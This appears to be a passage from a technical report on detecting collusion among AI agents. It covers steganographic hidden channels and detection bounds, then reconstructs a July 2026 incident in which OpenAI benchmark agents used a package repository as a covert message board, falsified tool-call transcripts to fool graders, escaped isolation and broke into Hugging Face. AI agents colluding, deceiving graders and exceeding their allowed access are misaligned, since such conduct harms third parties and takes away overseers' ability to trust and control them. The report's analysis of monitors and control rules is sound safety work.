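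This square root law is not universal. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking it "with a pinch of salt", since some models of the problem allow the hidden content to grow in proportion to the number of messages. For example, Wang and Moulin prove that a sender and receiver who share a secret key can communicate at a steady rate with zero divergence if the ordinary messages consist of independent symbols with a known distribution. Agents' conversations do not consist of independent symbols, but an operator that runs its own language model can calculate the probability of every word the model might produce, so it may be able to come close to this result.

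Pandey and colleagues tested two senders built on a small open-weight model. Each leaked one private fact per message while doing a routine task. A monitor that knew how the first sender chose its messages scored an AUROC of 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16, so small differences added up quickly. The second sender's messages stayed closer to the honest distribution. The same monitor scored only 0.540 against it, although the receiver still recovered the fact 97.7% of the time.

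Restricting the messages may work better than monitoring them. When the researchers reduced every message to a standard form, the receiver made the same decisions as before, and at most 0.028 bits of information about the private fact could get through. M could likewise replace the free-text confirmation with a button. B could still signal by choosing when to press the button, unless M also hides the timing.

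### Ghanem's bound for separate operators

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies these ideas to agents run by different organisations. The monitor sees some of their messages, tool calls and timings, but nothing inside the models. With α as the false alarm rate and ε as the divergence between the honest and colluding versions of everything the monitor sees, the main result is:

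TPR ≤ α + √(ε/2)

The proof is correct and combines the total variation bound with Pinsker's inequality. For example, an ε of 0.005 nats limits the monitor's advantage to 0.05.

The paper's other theoretical claims are less reliable. One is that a monitor that sees only a fraction ρ of the colluders' messages faces a divergence of at most ρε. This bound holds for independent messages. For correlated ones, Ghanem says that the formula overestimates what the monitor learns, but it can also underestimate it. If B sends every message twice and the monitor sees one copy of each, the monitor has all the evidence from half the messages, so the divergence is still ε rather than ε/2.

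The paper also claims, without proof, that there is a positive threshold r*, in hidden bits per round, below which detection is no better than chance. If colluders can match the honest distribution exactly, as in Wang and Moulin's setting, such a threshold exists. If they cannot, the square root law implies that hidden communication at any constant rate eventually becomes detectable, so over a long enough period the threshold is zero.

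Ghanem adds that giving colluders more channels, such as tools, lowers r*. This seems backwards, because with more channels colluders can spread the same hidden content more thinly, so higher rates stay hidden and r* should rise.

No measurements establish where the threshold lies for real agents. The paper labels every number in its results tables a placeholder, including the detection rates of its proposed detector.

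### The invisible cases

| What the colluders do | Why the logs look innocent | Observation that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Hide information in permitted messages | The messages have nearly the honest distribution | The private information behind each message, and any shared key |
| Divide the harm into ordinary-looking pieces | Each log has only one piece, or nobody can read the pieces | All the pieces, in a form that exposes the harm |
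| Use a channel outside every log, or leave an exchange out of both logs | The exchange left no record | An independent recorder on that channel |
| Rely on running similar models | There was no exchange to record | Reruns with a different rival or model |
| Cooperate in permitted ways for a harmful purpose | Honest agents would do the same | Instructions, private discussions and the operators' own records |

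### A channel outside every log

If B's developer phones C's developer with the price, the logs of B, C, D and M can be identical to those of an honest tender. A phone company or network provider might have a record of the contact, but usually not of what the developers said, and competitors can have good reasons to talk.

An independent gateway for the agents' outside traffic would record contact between agents during the tender, but not an agreement that their developers made before the tender opened and wrote into the agents' instructions. The investigator would also need those instructions.

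### Similar models that need no messages

Two copies of a model may be able to coordinate without communicating. Motwani and colleagues told GPT-4 to choose a complex coding scheme that a copy of itself would also choose. The two copies agreed in 20% of attempts at the least random setting and in 16% at a more random one. The researchers asked the model to coordinate, so this result shows only that such agreement is possible.

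In the tender, B and C could each reason that a copy of the same model would bid 940, and that neither needs to go lower. Their logs would contain two separate decisions and no path between them. Two honest agents with similar costs and the same habits could submit the same bids.

Reruns can help because they produce observations that the original tender did not. C's deployer could run C many times on the same documents, telling it in half the runs that its rival uses the same model and in the other half that its rival uses a different one. If C bids higher when told the models are the same, it is probably relying on its rival to bid high too. If its bids do not change, C may still be coordinating, for example because it predicts that any language model will reason as it does.

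### Harmful intent behind permitted cooperation

Suppose M allows suppliers to discuss delivery dates so that they do not book the same trucks. B and C agree that B will deliver in the north and C in the south. They might be doing this to save fuel, or to divide up the customers so that neither has to compete. The messages and the resulting bids could be the same in both cases.

If the purpose of the coordination made no difference to anything in the logs, the investigator needs other evidence of that purpose, starting with the agents' instructions. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* pairs each collusive run with one in which agents coordinate privately for an honest reason, with the same scenario, group size and speaking order. Anyone who reads the instructions can immediately tell the two runs apart.

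A model's activations are another possible source of evidence. But in that study's main experiments, they contain no evidence either until the colluder receives its instruction, because its input is identical to an honest agent's until then. After that, a probe mostly detects the instruction. The study also cites work by Das and colleagues in which a probe with a fixed threshold caught fewer colluders after the researchers warned the agents about it.

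Activations cannot reveal harmful intent that only the agents' operators hold. B's operator could tell its agent to "coordinate deliveries efficiently" while planning to divide the market. The agent would honestly follow an innocent instruction. The evidence would be in the operators' emails or in testimony from someone who worked for them.

### Does collusion eventually show in outcomes?

One might object that collusion can't do harm without affecting results such as prices, so a monitor could look only at those results and ignore messages.

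If prices always lie between 800 and 1,000, and the honest and collusive price distributions are a total variation distance of 0.05 apart, then collusion can raise the average price by at most 0.05 × 200 = 10. If the two distributions are identical, collusion cannot raise the average at all. Colluders who want to avoid detection from prices therefore have to limit how much they raise the average.

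However, this argument assumes that M knows what honest prices would have been. Suppose honest suppliers with costs of 890 bid 940. Colluding suppliers with costs of 700 could also bid 940, even though honest competition would have brought their price down to 750. The buyer loses 190 to the collusion, but M sees the same price in both cases. Audited cost records would distinguish the two cases, but M does not normally have those.

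Even with a known baseline, the harm can be small compared with ordinary variation. Suppose collusion adds 1% to every price, and honest prices follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10%. After a year of monthly tenders, the best possible test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the collusion only about 10% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 620 tenders, or more than 50 years. A large marketplace could reach 80% much sooner by pooling tenders, but only if the same suppliers were colluding in the tenders it pooled.

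Collusion may also cause harm that M does not measure. In the experiment by Pandey and colleagues, the first sender leaked the private fact in every one of 8,192 test rounds. Its accuracy at the routine task was 98.6%, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender, and given the statistical uncertainty, the true difference could have been zero. Ghanem likewise expects outcome-based detectors to be weaker when a low-rate channel leaves outcomes largely unchanged.

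Finally, eventual detection may come too late, because outcomes appear only after the buyer has paid. A finite log can never settle some suspicions, such as that C will one day punish B for undercutting. M could shorten the wait by asking a random sample of winning suppliers for their cost records after each tender, which would give it a baseline for honest prices before years of losses had built up.

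## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, reconstructed from several logs

The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated in writing, and most of what they wrote survived. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a specific vulnerability in a program to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

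OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But agents stuck on hard tasks found they could leave messages in a package repository, an internal service for installing software. They used it to collaborate on ways to cheat, reached the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face. This was collusion as this report uses the term, because the agents coordinated to break the rules of their test and harmed a third party. Unlike suppliers B and C, these agents all ran under one operator and rarely tried to hide from people.

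### Who held which records

| Party | Records it could hold | What those records could not show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents' transcripts, including their reasoning; the repository's contents; security alerts | Effects inside Hugging Face that the agents never saw |
| Hugging Face | Activity of accounts, uploads and servers | The message board, the agents' reasoning and, at first, whose agents they were |
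| Modal, a cloud company, and one of its customers | Activity in the customer's sandbox, which agents took over and used as a base | Why the agents were there |
| "Organization 1", which OpenAI does not name | Files that agents stored in one user's account | How the agents had obtained them |

Agents left files in public places, so outsiders had some evidence too. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, draws on more than 500 of these files.

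The fullest account of the coordination is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

### The warning signs

| Date | Who saw it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI | A security tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to agents using the repository as a message board. |
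| July 5 | OpenAI | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the repository. |
| July 11–13 | Hugging Face | Agents broke into its production systems, and it cut off their access on July 13. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | It disclosed the attack publicly. |
| July 19 | OpenAI | A security tool detected unusual activity on accounts connected with the repository. |
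| July 20 | Both | They discovered that they were investigating the same agents. |

The alerts of June 27 and July 5 came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so nobody could have connected them to it at the time, but responding to them could have prevented it. In June, OpenAI's responders found the message board and saw that it was being used to get into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. An internal team had already noticed an agent using a message board in May.

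In July, the responders treated the problem mainly as a software vulnerability. They rebuilt the repository, removed a credential that many agents shared, and blocked the vulnerable paths. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. OpenAI says the leaders of the incident response had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

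After the attack, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to autonomous agents but said the model behind them was unknown. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. The alert that OpenAI's security tool raised on July 19 contained nothing pointing to Hugging Face.

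The connection came from matching three kinds of records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Matching credentials are fairly weak evidence alone, because agents had found some exposed on the internet, where other attackers could have found them too. But Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's repository and the same Organization 1 account. Three such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

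This is like joining the tender's logs by file hash, since the companies had no shared trace identifier. If the companies had compared these values on July 17, and Hugging Face had already found them by then, they might have made the connection three days earlier. An even earlier clue came on July 10, when, according to METR, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server.

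### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days.

On July 27 the company published a full account, whose title the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion: A Technical Timeline of the July 2026 Incident*. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary. Hugging Face rebuilt about 17,600 actions from sandbox logs, grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, and matched them with its own platform logs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*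 gives the daily totals:

| Date | Reconstructed actions |
|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 |
| July 10 | 1,135 |
| July 11 | 7,677 |
| July 12 | 3,892 |
| July 13 | 1,130 |

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to this account, so it is not fully independent of OpenAI's own. The July 16 disclosure is more independent, since Hugging Face wrote it before anyone had made the connection. It described an attack that entered through a malicious dataset, spread through several internal systems over a weekend, and was controlled through public services. OpenAI's later account, based on records from the attacking side, agrees on all three points. The peak on July 11 also matches METR's finding that the message board was busiest that day.

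The platform records showed much less about how many agents took part and why. In its summary, Hugging Face refers to "the agent" and infers that it expected to find the benchmark's solutions on the platform. METR used the transcripts to count about 700 attackers and examine their reasons. It looked at 100 agents that joined during the hour when the most agents joined, and found that 97 were interested in how the test was scored and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. For about 60%, learning about the scoring seemed to be the main reason.

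### METR's reconstruction

One of METR's two data sets was a copy of the part of the repository that had served as the main message board. About 1.2 million of its roughly 20 million entries began with the letters agents used to mark messages. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. After reassembling them, METR counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. Including entries it could not classify, it put the total at over 70,000.

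The other was a set of about 1,300 agent transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the board's location and supplied 1,196, some of which it had already supplied.

METR linked the two by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. It concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. Agents that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from this count because of how OpenAI selected most of the transcripts.

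Agents chose the names they posted under, so METR also had to work out which agent had written each message. At first it was unsure whether each name belonged to one agent, and it mistook "PHASEONE", part of the name of an important coordinator, for a phase of a project. With the larger set of transcripts, it could trace almost any message to its author. It found that a name usually referred to one agent, though on July 13, for example, an agent admitted it had accidentally posted as another. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and METR counted 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents by the end of that day.

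The agents' reasoning also helped show whether one agent had influenced another or had only acted first. One agent created a mailbox on the board on July 9, and another did the same about five hours later. METR believes the two invented it separately, even though the timing suggests copying, because the second agent described the mailbox as a new idea in its reasoning. Another agent later looked at an existing mailbox and explicitly decided to copy it.

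All the colluding agents were OpenAI's, so its records alone were enough to show that they had coordinated. On July 10, an agent posted exposed Hugging Face credentials on the board. The next morning, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset and received confidential data from Hugging Face's server, and within half an hour Hugging Face's production credentials were on the board. OpenAI's transcripts and repository cover the agents' side of every step, while Hugging Face could see only the upload and its effects. Merging the two companies' records was necessary to identify the attacker, but not to show that the agents had worked together. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about cases like the tender, where the coordination is spread across companies.

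### How good the evidence is

| Question | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the agents' communication through the repository was in the part that METR analysed? | At least 95% | OpenAI's estimate, which METR did not check carefully |
| How much of the board's activity came from agents in METR's dataset? | Well over 95% | A random sample of 100 messages |
| How much of the activity on the board do the transcripts contain? | A bit over 90% | The same tracing, allowing for gaps in transcripts |
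| How many transcripts contain falsified tool calls? | At least 96, or about 7% | A search by AI models, which missed some cases |
| How accurate are the reconstructed times? | "Reasonably well-validated" | A comparison with 20 exact times |

METR searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each of the 100 sampled messages. It does not state exactly how many it found, but if it found 92, the Wilson formula used earlier to estimate a log's completeness from a sample would give a range of 85% to 96%. Showing that one agent's message reached another also requires a record of the second agent reading it, so the transcripts probably contain a smaller share of complete exchanges.

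The gaps are probably not spread evenly either. Many resulted from resets, which returned an agent's container to an earlier state and lost the recent part of its transcript. Two large waves of resets came late on July 10 and early on July 11, around the time the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face, so the transcripts could be least complete for the most important period. Messages on the board survived the resets, so METR could still find traces of some of the lost activity.

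METR drew its sample from the board, so the sample cannot measure communication elsewhere. Agents also exchanged information in other parts of the repository, on an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. METR believes these channels carried a small minority of the communication. But agents had described these channels in transcripts, and a channel that no agent mentioned would have been much harder to find.

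The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed the missing times, and OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls for comparison. Even if OpenAI had chosen those 20 at random and all had matched, up to about 14% of the reconstructed times could still be badly wrong, at 95% confidence.

METR's times for the main events agree closely with OpenAI's. METR puts the discovery of the credentials at around 09:40 UTC on July 10, and OpenAI puts it at 09:41. METR puts the first extraction of data from Hugging Face at about 04:40 UTC on July 11, and OpenAI puts it at 04:38. METR had not seen OpenAI's report, but both relied on OpenAI's records, so the agreement does not rule out an error in those records. However, METR reports that the agent found two working credentials, while OpenAI reports 14.

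The reconstructed times are less reliable for ordering events that happened close together. Three agents seem to have falsified tool calls before the first widely shared method for doing so appeared on the board. They may have discovered how to do this independently, but METR notes that its timestamps could be wrong. METR also discarded one even earlier case, partly because the transcript might have been out of order. When a transcript shows an agent reading a particular message, the order is certain even without reliable timestamps.

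The agents believed an automated grader would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, so they developed ways to make a transcript show a different action or result from the real one. METR found only small, obvious tests of these methods, but acknowledges that its search could have missed subtler falsification.

METR found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the graders and monitors used a different record, but METR guesses that a grader would have used transcripts like the ones METR received.

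The message board could also have changed before anyone copied it. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had regained administrator control of the repository. METR saw agents try to delete messages and fail, but it had no transcripts from July 19. Hashes published while the board was in use would have exposed later deletions. Agents also read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool on July 19, so investigators should be careful about treating that tool's records as independent.

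**AI analysts.** Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for METR to check in full. One missed a large amount of data while making a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine, and the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear.

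GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found no sign that the analysts had lied, but says it might not have noticed if they had. Repeating part of the analysis with a model from another developer would have been a useful check.

I think the main findings are still well supported. The messages directly show large-scale coordination, and Hugging Face's records independently confirm the attack. The exact counts, the agents' motives and the order of closely spaced events are less certain because they depend more on the AI analysts and the reconstructed times.

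### Which rule would have raised an alarm

The most relevant cross-agent rule is isolation, which forbids agents in the test from receiving information from one another. In Causal Past Logic, the rule is that ¬P_B(*posted*) holds at every event of agent A, for every pair of different agents A and B. Here *posted* means that an agent has written something of its own in the repository. An agent breaks the rule as soon as it reads another's message.

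The next table compares this rule with two others, using the times in the OpenAI and METR reports. Times in the last column are measured back from 04:38 on July 11, when agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's server.

| Rule | Logs needed | Earliest alarm | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent reaches the internet | The repository's outgoing connections | July 8, 00:06 | 77 hours |
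| No agent reads another agent's message | The repository's reads and writes, with agents' identities | July 8, by about 17:00 | 60 hours |
| No agent uses a credential that another agent posted | The message board and the agents' transcripts | July 10, after 09:41 | Up to 19 hours |

All of these logs belonged to OpenAI, so Hugging Face could not have checked any of the three rules. It could have revoked the posted credentials if OpenAI had told it about them on July 10. One forbidden connection is enough to trigger the earliest alarm, without a cross-agent rule.

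The isolation rule could have worked even earlier. An agent posted a request for a missing file on May 12, and others found notes like it the next day, almost two months before the attack. But many agents shared one credential at the time, so a monitor might also have needed the transcripts or some other record of which agent made each request.

The rule also needs an exception for ordinary use, because the repository keeps a copy of a package when one agent installs it and may send that copy to the next agent. The monitor should therefore track individual entries, as with the files on document service D, and exempt approved packages that the agents have not altered.

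These warning times assume that OpenAI had written the rule in advance, ran the monitor live and acted on the alarm. The last assumption seems the most doubtful, because responders already knew on June 27 that agents were exchanging messages, which is what an isolation monitor would have reported. Deciding beforehand to stop the test after any confirmed violation would have helped more. OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

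### Would OpenAI's production guardrails have detected it?

OpenAI claims that the guardrails it uses for customers would have detected the incident as unsafe. It supports this with three kinds of evidence.

OpenAI says that cybersecurity classifiers would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym answers, which is plausible. METR thinks the classifiers would likely also have blocked many actions in the attack, although it did not investigate this. But ExploitGym asks agents to exploit software, so a classifier that flags ExploitGym answers would also flag an agent that was following the rules, which is why OpenAI turned the classifiers off. Flagging those answers would therefore not show that the classifiers could distinguish the assigned work from an attack on Hugging Face.

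**System prompts and software.** In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the system prompts and software that customers get. This is evidence of prevention rather than detection. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly, about seven of the 700 attackers would remain, and one agent was enough to find the credentials that others then used.

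**Auto-review** is a mode in which another model reviews actions that require extra permissions. OpenAI ran it on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This is the best support for the claim, but OpenAI gives neither the number of transcripts nor a false alarm rate, and it chose transcripts that it already knew were involved. From July 11, some agents could also make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran, so a reviewer relying on the transcript might have approved the real one.

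These tests make it likely that the guardrails would have flagged something, but they don't show that OpenAI would have recognised a coordinated attack, because none of them covered a rule about what agents did together.

OpenAI makes the stronger claim that a newer system, which monitors agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The timing is believable, because the new message board was already about 36 hours old by then and many agents had written about it plainly, with one calling it a "covert mailbox among agents."

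However, OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident and publishes no test results for the claim, which METR did not check. False alarms could also be a problem with tens of thousands of agents running. OpenAI could test the claim by giving an outside group a mix of transcripts from the incident and ordinary tests, and having it measure how many of each the monitor flags.
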